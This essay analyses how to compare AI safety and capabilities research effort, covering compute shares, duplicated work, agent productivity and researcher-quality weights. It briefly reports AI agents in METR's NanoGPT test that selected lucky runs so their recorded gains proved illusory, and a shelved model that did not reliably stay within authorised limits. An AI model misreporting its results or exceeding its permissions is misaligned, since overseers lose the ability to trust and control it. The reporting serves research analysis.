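AI agents also make it harder to say which input a chip counts towards. A chip counts towards K when it runs an experiment and towards L when it runs an agent, because the agent supplies labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its total research compute could have stayed the same while its mix of labour and experiments changed a great deal.

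Suppose research labour and experiment compute have equal weights in a company's research effort, and the company moves a fifth of its experiment chips to running agents, which triples its research labour. Its effort rises by 26 percent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.5, by 55 percent if σ is 1 and by 76 percent if σ is 2.58. If σ is close to zero, effort falls by 20 percent, because the company has fewer experiments and no use for the extra labour.

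Companies are moving chips to agents, which suggests that their managers don't believe σ is close to zero. This evidence is limited because OpenAI's starting share isn't public. A hundredfold rise could be from 0.1 percent of research compute to 10 percent, and moving a tenth of the chips is a much smaller risk than moving half.

### What one more safety researcher adds

Safety research projects differ widely in how much compute they need. Trying to prove what a training method can guarantee takes almost none. Testing a finished model with cleverly worded requests takes enough to run the model. But showing that a new training method makes the most capable models safer may require training a model nearly as large as those, perhaps several times.

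Experiments on small models can mislead researchers about larger ones. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A safety team with only the smaller models might have concluded that the method was useless. But the same interviews suggested that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on narrower data) takes a small fraction of compute and depends more on talent. Much safety work consists of fine-tuning, so it may need fewer chips than its connection with frontier models suggests.

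Suppose two safety teams have 40 people each. One works on theory and needs no compute. The other tests training methods on large models, and its effort depends on researchers and compute with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. Hiring 40 more theorists would double the theory team's effort if they don't duplicate each other's work. Hiring 40 more people for the other team without adding chips would raise its effort by a third. Halving the compute budget would leave the theory team unaffected and cut the other team's effort by a third. In both cases, the teams' headcounts would stay equal while their effort changed by different amounts.

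Most technical safety researchers may lack access to large amounts of compute. The big AI companies employ 14 percent of them on McAleese's figures, or 41 percent using Glass.ai's. The rest work at nonprofits, universities and smaller firms, few of which could train a frontier model. This may matter little if they choose problems that suit their resources. But if the most important problems need frontier-scale compute, adding people outside the big companies does much less for safety than you would expect from the headcount.

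If two fields share the same F, the ratio of their effort must lie between the ratio of their headcounts and the ratio of their compute. Suppose, for illustration, that safety has 20 percent of a company's researchers and 6 percent of its research compute. Capabilities then has 4 times the people and almost 16 times the compute. Starting from equal weights for safety's own mix of inputs, the ratio of effort is 6.4 at σ = 0.5, 7.9 at σ = 1 and 9.1 at σ = 2.58. This range is narrower than one might expect from the hundredfold row of the table, because here both inputs differ in the same direction.

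The weak point is the assumption that safety and capabilities work share the same F. If safety work needs less compute, as Anthropic says it usually does, a low share of compute may do little harm, and the true ratio could be closer to the headcount ratio or even below it. But a team may also have a low share because it asked for more compute and didn't get it, and the share alone can't distinguish the two cases.

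### Compute promised and compute used

OpenAI's superalignment team shows how a safety team can have researchers but too little compute. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and pledged it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike left in May 2024 and said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had not kept its pledge.

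Even a company that kept such a promise might give safety a shrinking share of its compute. The pledge covered a fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023, a fixed amount, and AI companies' compute has grown very quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If a company's compute tripled every year, a fifth of the original amount would be 7 percent of the total after one year, 2 percent after two and less than 1 percent after three. Reading "20 percent" as a lasting share would then overestimate safety's compute many times over.

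Anthropic has since published the shares of its compute that it actually used for safety, though only for one week of July 2026 and by its own definition of safety. As discussed earlier, safety accounted for 6 percent of all AI research and development compute and 12 percent of compute for AI-driven research. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a share of all the compute the company had secured, including compute for training models and serving customers.

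Taken together, Anthropic's two figures imply that safety teams put slightly more than twice as large a share of their compute into agents as the company's other researchers did, if the compute for AI-driven research is part of the larger total. Safety teams therefore use more labour relative to experiments. That fits Anthropic's view that safety research needs less compute, but it would also fit teams that turn to agents because they can't get enough chips for large experiments. Figures on how much compute safety teams had requested would help distinguish between these explanations.

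## Work that is duplicated or abandoned

Even in a field with skilled people and plenty of chips, some effort goes into work that others are already doing or that researchers later drop, and a headcount includes all of it. The research equation accounts for duplication through the exponent λ, which applies to effort after people and compute have been combined.

Suppose ten people each choose a research question without knowing what the others have chosen. Some will probably choose the same one, and if two of them find the same answer, the field gains one result from two people's work. The overlap grows with a hundred people, because the most promising questions attract many researchers. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

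If capabilities research has 50 times the effort of safety research and the two fields are otherwise alike, capabilities progress is 50^λ times as fast. That is 50 times at λ = 1, about 19 times at λ = 0.75 and about 7 times at λ = 0.5.

A single exponent λ may not fit a field at every size. At λ = 0.4, a field of 1,000 researchers advances 2.5 times as fast as a field of 100, which is believable if the first hundred have already taken the obvious questions. But the same exponent implies that 1,000 researchers are only 16 times as fast as one, which is much harder to believe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests one reason λ might fall as a field grows. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving later arrivals with work that is harder to split.

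### Why nobody knows λ

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier economic estimates of λ, the exponent on research effort, and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, 50 times the effort gives 2.2 times the progress. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research inputs by labour. A poor measure of inputs can produce a low estimate of λ, because progress will seem to respond weakly to an input that doesn't drive it.

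Even with good measures, it is hard to separate crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research effort grows by 4 percent a year, that technology improves by 1.25 percent a year, and that λ, the crowding parameter, is 0.75. It sets β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. In steady growth, technology improves at λ/β times the growth rate of effort, and 0.75/2.4 × 4 percent is 1.25 percent. But λ = 0.5 with β = 1.6 fits the same history equally well, as does λ = 1 with β = 3.2, and the three pairs imply very different progress in a field that suddenly has 50 times the effort.

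Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, ran into this problem with American productivity data from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and research effort rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 yearly observations gave about as much information about λ as three independent ones. They estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and couldn't rule out a value of zero, which would mean the measured effort had no effect on productivity.

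Erdil and colleagues had more success with Stockfish, an open-source chess program, when they compared its efficiency with the number of tests its developers' shared platform completed each day. The number of tests didn't track the program's progress as closely, so they could estimate λ separately, at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. However, a test is closer to an experiment than to a researcher, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of doubling staff. Erdil and colleagues also didn't correct for the possibility that developers run more tests when progress looks likely.

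For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, the estimates of λ used only a single long-run rate of improvement and a count of published authors. Their 90 percent intervals ran from about 0.2 to 11. The starting assumptions alone gave an interval from 0.08 to 12.7, so the data narrowed the range only a little.

| Source of λ | λ | Progress with 50 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average of economic studies (Sequeira and Neves) | 0.2 | 2.2 times |
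| Chess program (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.39 | 4.6 times |
| Assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 19 times |
| Main assumption of Bloom and colleagues | 1 | 50 times |
| American productivity (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.33 | 180 times |

The last row is probably noise, since it would mean researchers help one another so much that each newcomer adds more than the one before. None of the estimates comes from AI research, and they describe different inputs, so averaging them would not give a better number.

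### A ceiling that moves

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that trying harder to find the right λ may be a mistake if the ability to use many researchers at once changes over time. Standard models allow for diminishing returns, but they still assume that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose engineers try to double its productivity in ten minutes. However many engineers there are, they have to find, install and test one improvement before they can start on the next.

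One proposal is that effective research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the "parallelization technology" that lets people divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Suppose current tools let each field use at most 2,000 researchers productively. If capabilities has 5,000 researchers and safety has 600, capabilities has 8.3 times as many researchers but only 3.3 times as much useful effort. Better tools that raised the limit to 4,000 would increase the useful effort ratio to 6.7, even if neither field hired anyone.

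Part of the limit on the speed of AI research comes from experiments whose steps must happen in order, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make any one of them finish sooner. The rest comes from coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects agents to be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and experiment logs directly. But copies of one model also share its biases. In his example, Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein.

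Automating research makes the ceiling more important because the number of agents can grow so quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares improvements in algorithmic efficiency to population growth, since they let the same chips run more automated researchers. What happens next depends, in Trammell's model, on how quickly the ceiling rises:

1. If it rises at least as fast as the research inputs, progress can accelerate as the standard models predict.
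2. If it rises more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
3. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

Trammell thinks a shortage of inputs has usually been the tighter limit, though he acknowledges that researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling moves. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. The time limit helps separate crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem.

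*AReaL-RSI* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating AI research agents, offers a small piece of evidence that organisation can improve the best result a group reaches. In one test, agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. Agents that shared results and had different roles produced kernels that took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those of agents working independently, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less time than those of agents that shared results but had no special roles. Sharing without roles must therefore have been worse than working alone in at least one case, probably because agents that see the same early success all copy it.

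### Rivals, coincidences and replications

Secrecy leads to duplicated work in capabilities research. If three companies each spend a year discovering the same way to cut training costs, a headcount includes all three teams, but the field has gained only one idea. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the details of its training. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training method. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

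Researchers also make the same discovery at the same time when nobody is hiding anything. In September 2023, a group outside the big companies published a paper on using sparse autoencoders to study language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope people can read these features as concepts. Anthropic published similar results a few weeks later. Open publication could stop a third group from spending a year on the same work, but it couldn't have prevented this overlap, because papers appear when most of the work is over.

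Deliberate replication looks the same as accidental duplication in a headcount, but it isn't waste. METR (2026) let AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents' own records showed progress, but when METR retested the final algorithms, those from two of the older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were no faster than the starting point. The agents had been selecting lucky runs. Without the retests, someone might have built on improvements that didn't exist.

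There is little direct evidence on whether secret capabilities work is duplicated more than published safety work. The best indirect evidence comes from patents. A 1999 American law made most patent applications public about two years earlier than before. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents affected by the law with matching European patents that weren't. After the change, very similar American patents overlapped less and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that earlier publication reduced duplicated research.

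The same mechanism should operate in AI, though some capabilities research is open and some safety research may stay private. Muon, a training method that cut the time needed to train NanoGPT by 21 percent, came from open work on the public competition, and several developers of much larger models adopted it. Employees also carry ideas between companies when they change jobs. Safety teams inside companies need not publish everything they learn.

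Secrecy probably makes capabilities work more repetitive on balance, though this reading would be easier to test if companies disclosed what they had tried. Even a modest difference between the fields would matter. Suppose one person working alone would advance either field equally fast, and that capabilities has 5,000 people and safety has 100. If λ, the exponent on the number of people, is 0.75 in both fields, capabilities advances about 19 times as fast as safety. If secrecy lowers λ to 0.5 in capabilities alone, it advances about 2.2 times as fast.

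### Picking the low apples

AI agents can repeat one another's work even when they take turns. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to clearing an apple tree. A robot picks low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while a person is slower but can reach them all. Writing h for the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

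apples remaining = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x is the amount of money spent and r is how quickly spending it leads to finding apples still on the tree. The subscript H stands for people and A for agents. The first term describes the low apples, which people and agents both pick. The second describes the high apples, which agents don't pick, so agent spending doesn't make it smaller.

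Suppose agents can reach 30 percent of the apples (h = 0.3) and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1).

| Units of money spent | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 3.4 | 29% | 29% |
| 6.8 | 30% | 49% |

With 3.4 units of money, agents do as well as people, but doubling the spending adds 20 percentage points for people and only about one for agents (last row). The second agent adds little because the first has already picked nearly everything it can reach. This loss differs from the one λ measures because it would be just as large if the second agent started a month after the first had finished.

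With these numbers, the cheapest plan is to spend the first 1.35 units on agents, who pick 22 percent of the apples, and the rest on people. The agents produce an early jump in progress, but once they stop, people pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per unit of money as they would have without them. A model with a longer reach brings another jump. If new models arrive often enough, the jumps may look like steady progress.

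AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut training time by 11 percent, though Karpathy didn't consider them groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT competition, two changes from AI systems saved about 1 percent each, far less than the Muon optimizer did.

METR used the apple-picking idea to measure how much agents can do before people become better value. Two experienced NanoGPT competitors indicated that a 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated that agents were better value than people only for the first $0 to $3,000 spent, depending on the model. At the top of that range, agents did about as much as a person could in two or three days. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates, from a very loose reading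 of other evidence, range from a week to a month of professional work.

METR thinks its setup was inefficient, and newer models may reach higher apples. The apple-picking model also leaves out agents that help a person rather than working alone, and the chance that a human discovery will create new low apples. Including either would make agents more valuable than the table implies. But the model is still a good reason not to multiply the work of one agent by the 30,000 that Anthropic runs.

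### All of the engineering, little of the research

The NanoGPT competition has a clear score, which suits agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested them on questions that have no such score. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional chips to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

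The agents did all of the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The people running the test had to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the research. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' early ideas resembled the human authors' first ideas, so they failed at a later stage. Both agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments.

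Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all of the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading and had their own approach to compare it with. The larger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of it comes from improving well-defined scores, agents that are excellent engineers could speed up capabilities a great deal. Safety might gain less if more of its questions, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, lack a score.

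### What a dropped project leaves behind

The agents in that experiment show how a researcher can abandon an idea without learning much about it. A negative result is useful to others only if the test could have detected a positive one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, abandoned an idea in a way that others could learn from.

In March 2025 the team announced that it would give less priority to research on sparse autoencoders. It had tested whether they helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team kept them as a tool and found them useful for finding flaws in datasets, but it suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

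A 2024 headcount would have counted everyone working on autoencoders at full weight. Their work did have some value, since comparing autoencoders with probes showed that probes, which take little compute, were a good way to monitor models. It also gave other teams a reason to move people elsewhere, although some kept working on autoencoders and related methods. How much of the original effort was wasted depends on whether that later work succeeds.

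OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, when its co-leads, Leike and Sutskever, left. Some members moved to other teams, so a count of safety staff could have stayed almost the same even though the team's four-year plan had ended. The team had already published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, which is a small-scale version of people supervising superhuman AI. The team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Other researchers continued this work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which parallel AI agents looked for better ways to train strong models with weak ones.

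Capabilities teams also drop finished work. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. United Daily News reported that Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro while continuing to release smaller Flash models. A count of capabilities staff and compute would still include what went into both models.

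The effort spent on a shelved model should still be counted, because the company can use the model internally, train smaller models on its answers and apply what it learned about training to the next one. OpenAI also learned from the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra one way a more capable model could fail, which is useful to safety research. The shelved model may therefore have advanced both capabilities and safety, but a list of released products would show neither gain.

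### Results that nobody writes up

DeepMind's team published its disappointing results, but researchers often don't. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) examined 221 survey experiments accepted by a single American research programme. The programme kept records of every study, so the paper could also track those that never appeared in a journal. Strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up, and 40 points more likely to be published. About two thirds of the null results were never written up.

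Journals were only part of the problem, because most of the missing studies were never submitted. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 said they gave up on it because they thought it had no chance of publication. These were social scientists with no commercial rivals, so the habit can persist without secrecy.

When a failure goes unreported, other teams may repeat the work. If an idea takes three months to fail and ten teams try it in turn, they spend 30 months on it, 27 of which a report from the first team could have saved. AI agents may increase the number of unreported failures because they make it so easy to try ideas. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference, announce the accepted ones and never mention the rest. METR likewise warns that reports of AI contributions to research favour the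 successes.

Safety researchers can publish a failure without helping a competitor, but a company that reveals which expensive training idea failed saves its rivals the money they would have spent trying it. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to keep secret the capabilities failures whose publication would prevent the most duplicated work.

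## Weighting inputs by researcher quality

The obvious way to improve a headcount is to give better researchers more weight, which requires a number for how much better they are. Whoever does the counting can estimate it themselves, infer it from salaries or ask other researchers.

### The quality-adjusted research year

The main attempt in AI safety to weight inputs by researcher quality is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). Analysts devised it in 2023 for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that wanted to compare ways of drawing people into safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies it to prizes and conference events, and a companion analysis applies it to student programmes.

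One QARY is a year's work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community. The scientist works at peak productivity, in the present, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to make models withstand inputs meant to fool them. Three weights convert other people's work into this unit:

- **Type of researcher.** A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1.
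- **Ability.** Someone whose hour is worth two hours from an average researcher of the same type counts as 2.
- **Relevance.** CAIS gave a weight of 10 to research on trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates in a model), so an hour on trojans counts as ten hours on adversarial robustness.

A person's total over a 60-year period is then

QARYs = type × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

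Productivity is relative to the person's own peak. A programme's benefit is the participants' total with the programme minus their total without it.

The time discount lowers the value of research by 20 percent for each year it is delayed. The analysts reasoned that young research topics often grow exponentially, so a topic that started a year earlier might have 20 percent more researchers now. At this rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thinks the best safety work must wait for more advanced models might value later research more highly. If they raised its value by 20 percent a year, one year of research today would be worth 0.23 years of research done eight years from now.

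| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
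| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The best programme produces about 6,000 times as much per dollar as the worst. The analysts warned that the social event wouldn't scale well, and they offered the results as a starting point for discussion.

### How a conference social came first

The calculation for the social starts with roughly 300 attendees, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. To begin with, the analysts assumed that each attendee was an average scientist who would shift 1 percent of her research to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. That is 0.6 QARYs each, or about 180 in total. They then replaced the simple assumptions one at a time:

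| Step | QARYs |
|---|---|
| Attendees, each shifting 1 percent of her research | 180 |
| Weight by type of researcher (many were professors) | 400 |
| Use CAIS's estimates of ability and relevance | 2,100 |
| Allow for productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount | 150 |

Dividing 150 by the cost of $5,200 gives 29,000 per million dollars.

The largest increase comes from relevance. A reader of the code calculated that the average relevance of attendees' research rose from 0.206 to 0.257, or 25 percent. The reader was surprised that a social would have such an effect, or would produce about half a QARY per attendee. They also noticed that the code seemed to assume 400 attendees in one place and an average of about 312 in another, though they weren't confident they had understood it.

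The analysts judged the other programmes against the two rows for funding people directly, and readers had trouble with those too. One reader couldn't see how a scientist could do 84 years of research in one year. The hypothetical scientist has an ability of 10 and works on a topic with a relevance of 10, which gives 100. The time discount and a small allowance for productivity reduce this to 84. For the PhD student, the same 100 becomes roughly 100 × 0.1 for type × 0.5 for productivity × 5 years × 0.5 for the discount, or 12.5. More exact figures give less than 9.

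Another reader looked for the ability of 10 in the published code and found every ability set to 1. A third asked how CAIS chose its weights for type and ability, and which inputs came from evidence and which from its own views. In reply to questions about the baselines, one participant defended the tenfold gap between scientists and PhD students by pointing to how few students become scientists and to the difference in their citations.

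The analysts surveyed people who run such programmes, but said that most of the assumptions in the student analysis came second-hand after "a short moment of thought" and that they then adjusted them for consistency. They also calculated that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated impact by a factor of a thousand. In a hypothetical example, they cut the trojan prize's award money by $15,000 and changed its topic to preventing AI systems from seeking power, which has a relevance of 100. The benefit rose from 26 QARYs to 490.

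Relevance weights also make QARYs hard to use for comparing safety with capabilities, because the unit measures value to safety and most capabilities research would have a relevance near zero. The other two weights could apply to both fields, but they depend on judgement just as much. Suppose capabilities has 2,500 scientists and 2,500 engineers, while safety has 40 professors, 260 scientists and 300 engineers or PhD students. Capabilities has 8.3 times as many researchers, but CAIS's weights for type give the fields 2,750 and 690 scientist-equivalents, a ratio of 4. The 40 professors supply 58 percent of safety's total, and if each counts as 3 scientists rather than 10, the ratio is 6.7. A weight of 0.1 for engineers also looks very low in a field where MATS's interviewees complained of a shortage of people who can supervise and build.

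### Pay as a weight

National statisticians have a similar problem, because an hour worked by a trainee adds less to output than an hour worked by an experienced engineer. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) sorts workers by age, sex, education and industry into 684 categories. It weights the change in each category's hours by that category's share of all labour income, on the reasoning that employers in a competitive market pay people roughly what their work adds to output. The ONS used to call the result "quality-adjusted labour input" and now calls it "compositionally adjusted". The newer name is more accurate, since age and qualifications are only proxies for skill.

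Adjusting for worker quality can reverse a trend. In American semiconductor manufacturing, hours worked fell by 1.4 percent in 2021, but labour input rose by 0.9 percent, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental Labor Composition for Detailed Industries* (2023). Skilled and experienced workers, whose hours the industry had cut in 2020, were working more again. Bloom and colleagues used the same idea when they divided research spending by an average wage to get a number of researchers.

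Weighting researchers by pay has the advantage that employers know the researchers and lose money if they misjudge them, but in AI the differences in pay are probably much larger than the differences in quality. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a star at a leading company. Weighting by pay would therefore count one star as 600 postdocs.

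Epoch AI explains much of this gap with what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. A small advantage in ability can produce a huge advantage in pay if a person's work can reach a very large market, as a singer's recordings can, and if extra people can't make up for lower quality. For example, Usain Bolt won the 2012 Olympic 100 metres by 0.12 seconds, and no number of slightly slower sprinters could together have beaten him. AI research meets the first condition because one improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users. It may meet the second because companies have only enough chips for a limited number of large experiments.

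In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something from three of them, and a very good one learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they learn from the same two.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each insight in this example is worth $20 million a year to the company and a very good researcher earns $1 million. The star's insights are worth $60 million and the other researcher's $40 million, so the company would gain by hiring the star instead at any salary below $21 million. If rivals bid her pay up to that level, she earns 21 times as much for being 1.5 times as good. Weighting researchers by pay would then overstate her contribution by a factor of 14 relative to the other researcher's.

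The example depends on the very good researchers all learning from the same two experiments. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of learning something from any given experiment, two of them would together learn from 3.6 experiments on average, more than the star's three. The company would then have little reason to pay the star 21 times as much. Pay therefore exaggerates quality more when researchers are more alike, which also leads them to duplicate more of each other's work.

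Pay can also differ for reasons other than researcher quality. Companies that think they are in a race for an enormous prize may pay heavily for a slight advantage, and Meta reportedly offered packages of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI. A recruit may also know the results of expensive experiments that her new employer hasn't run. That knowledge is valuable to the company, but the field learns nothing when she moves. Epoch AI also says that companies might misjudge how much quality matters. It doesn't measure how much of the pay gap each cause explains, and it knows of no good way to measure researcher quality.

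Pay is an even worse guide to researcher quality when one of the fields is largely outside the market. The ONS warns that earnings may not reflect workers' contributions in nonprofits and the public sector, where output has no market price. Much safety research takes place in nonprofits and universities. A researcher who accepts a lower salary there because she cares about the work would get less weight for the same research.

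By McAleese's count, 14 percent of technical safety researchers work at the big companies. Suppose they earn $1 million each, other safety researchers earn $150,000, and all capabilities researchers earn $1 million. Weighting researchers by pay would then raise the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 8.3 to 1 to 31 to 1, even if the two fields had equally good people.

Statistical agencies avoid part of the problem by weighting large groups of workers. The BLS uses each group's median hourly wage, which a few very large pay packages would barely change. A count of AI researchers could similarly use median pay by job level. This would remove most of the superstar effect, but it would leave the pay gap between companies and nonprofits and ignore differences among people at the same level.

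### Experts as judges

Researchers could instead judge one another's work directly. The best evidence on how well this would work in AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the Anthropic benchmark mentioned earlier, which tests whether AI models can predict which safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four to each question. Each researcher scored the proposals from 1 to 5 alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. For the final benchmark, they kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear,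 which left 92 pairs.

They then compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. Excluding ties, the two agreed on 77 percent of 85 pairs. Baig and colleagues treat this as the accuracy of a human expert, but it is a rate of agreement, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. For many pairs, no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from two people, which they think slightly lowers the estimate. The estimate also depends on which pairs were dropped to limit repeated proposals, and other ways of choosing them gave figures between 70 and 82 percent.

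AI models scored between about 41 and 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the best, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing. Reversing the order of the same two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. So AI models can't yet replace experts as a source of weights, at least for this kind of judgement.

Before filtering, researchers' first impressions agreed only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent for strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and to 83 percent when the scores also differed by at least two points, although only 18 pairs met that condition. Even after discussion, agreement was close to chance for researchers who reported weak or medium confidence. Experts can therefore recognise large differences in quality when they know the topic and have talked it over, but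 a quick rating from one colleague is a poor basis for ranking people.

More judges would help somewhat. If one proposal really is better and two judges make independent errors at the same rate, agreement of 53 percent means that each is right about 62 percent of the time. A majority of five such judges would be right about 72 percent of the time. But Baig and colleagues went through the recorded discussions and found that only 17 percent of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21 percent they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. A larger panel would average these views, but the result would still depend on who was on it. One of the ten researchers supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs.

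Ranking people is also harder than ranking proposals. A good proposal shows that someone can choose a question, but not that they can finish the experiment or supervise others. Scores from 1 to 5 don't measure how many times better one researcher is than another. The guide for judges described a 3 as the level of a research fellow and a 5 as that of an experienced full-time researcher, but didn't specify how many fellows one full-time researcher is worth. Someone would have to choose that number, as CAIS chose its weights.

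A comparison between fields would also need judges who rate both on the same scale. The experts who agreed about safety proposals might not know how to compare them with a plan for cheaper training.

### The same two teams, three ratios

An invented example shows how much the choice of weight matters. A company team and a nonprofit team have ten people each:

| | Company seniors | Company juniors | Nonprofit seniors | Nonprofit juniors |
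|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Seniority weight | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ability, as a panel judges it | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Pay | $3 million | $800,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |

Multiplying each weight by the number of people gives the team totals:

| Method | Company team | Nonprofit team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Seniority | 14 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Judged ability | 15 | 12.5 | 1.2 |
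| Pay | $12.4 million | $2.25 million | 5.5 |

The nonprofit team looks stronger by seniority because half its members are senior. The company team looks slightly stronger by judged ability and far stronger by pay. The choice of measure changes the ratio between the teams almost eightfold and changes which team looks stronger.

Suppose the company replaces one of its seniors with a star who is 1.5 times as able and earns $30 million. The ratio by judged ability rises from 1.2 to 1.3, while the ratio by pay rises from 5.5 to 17.5. The seniority ratio stays at 0.7, and any error from the panel misjudging the juniors is also unchanged.

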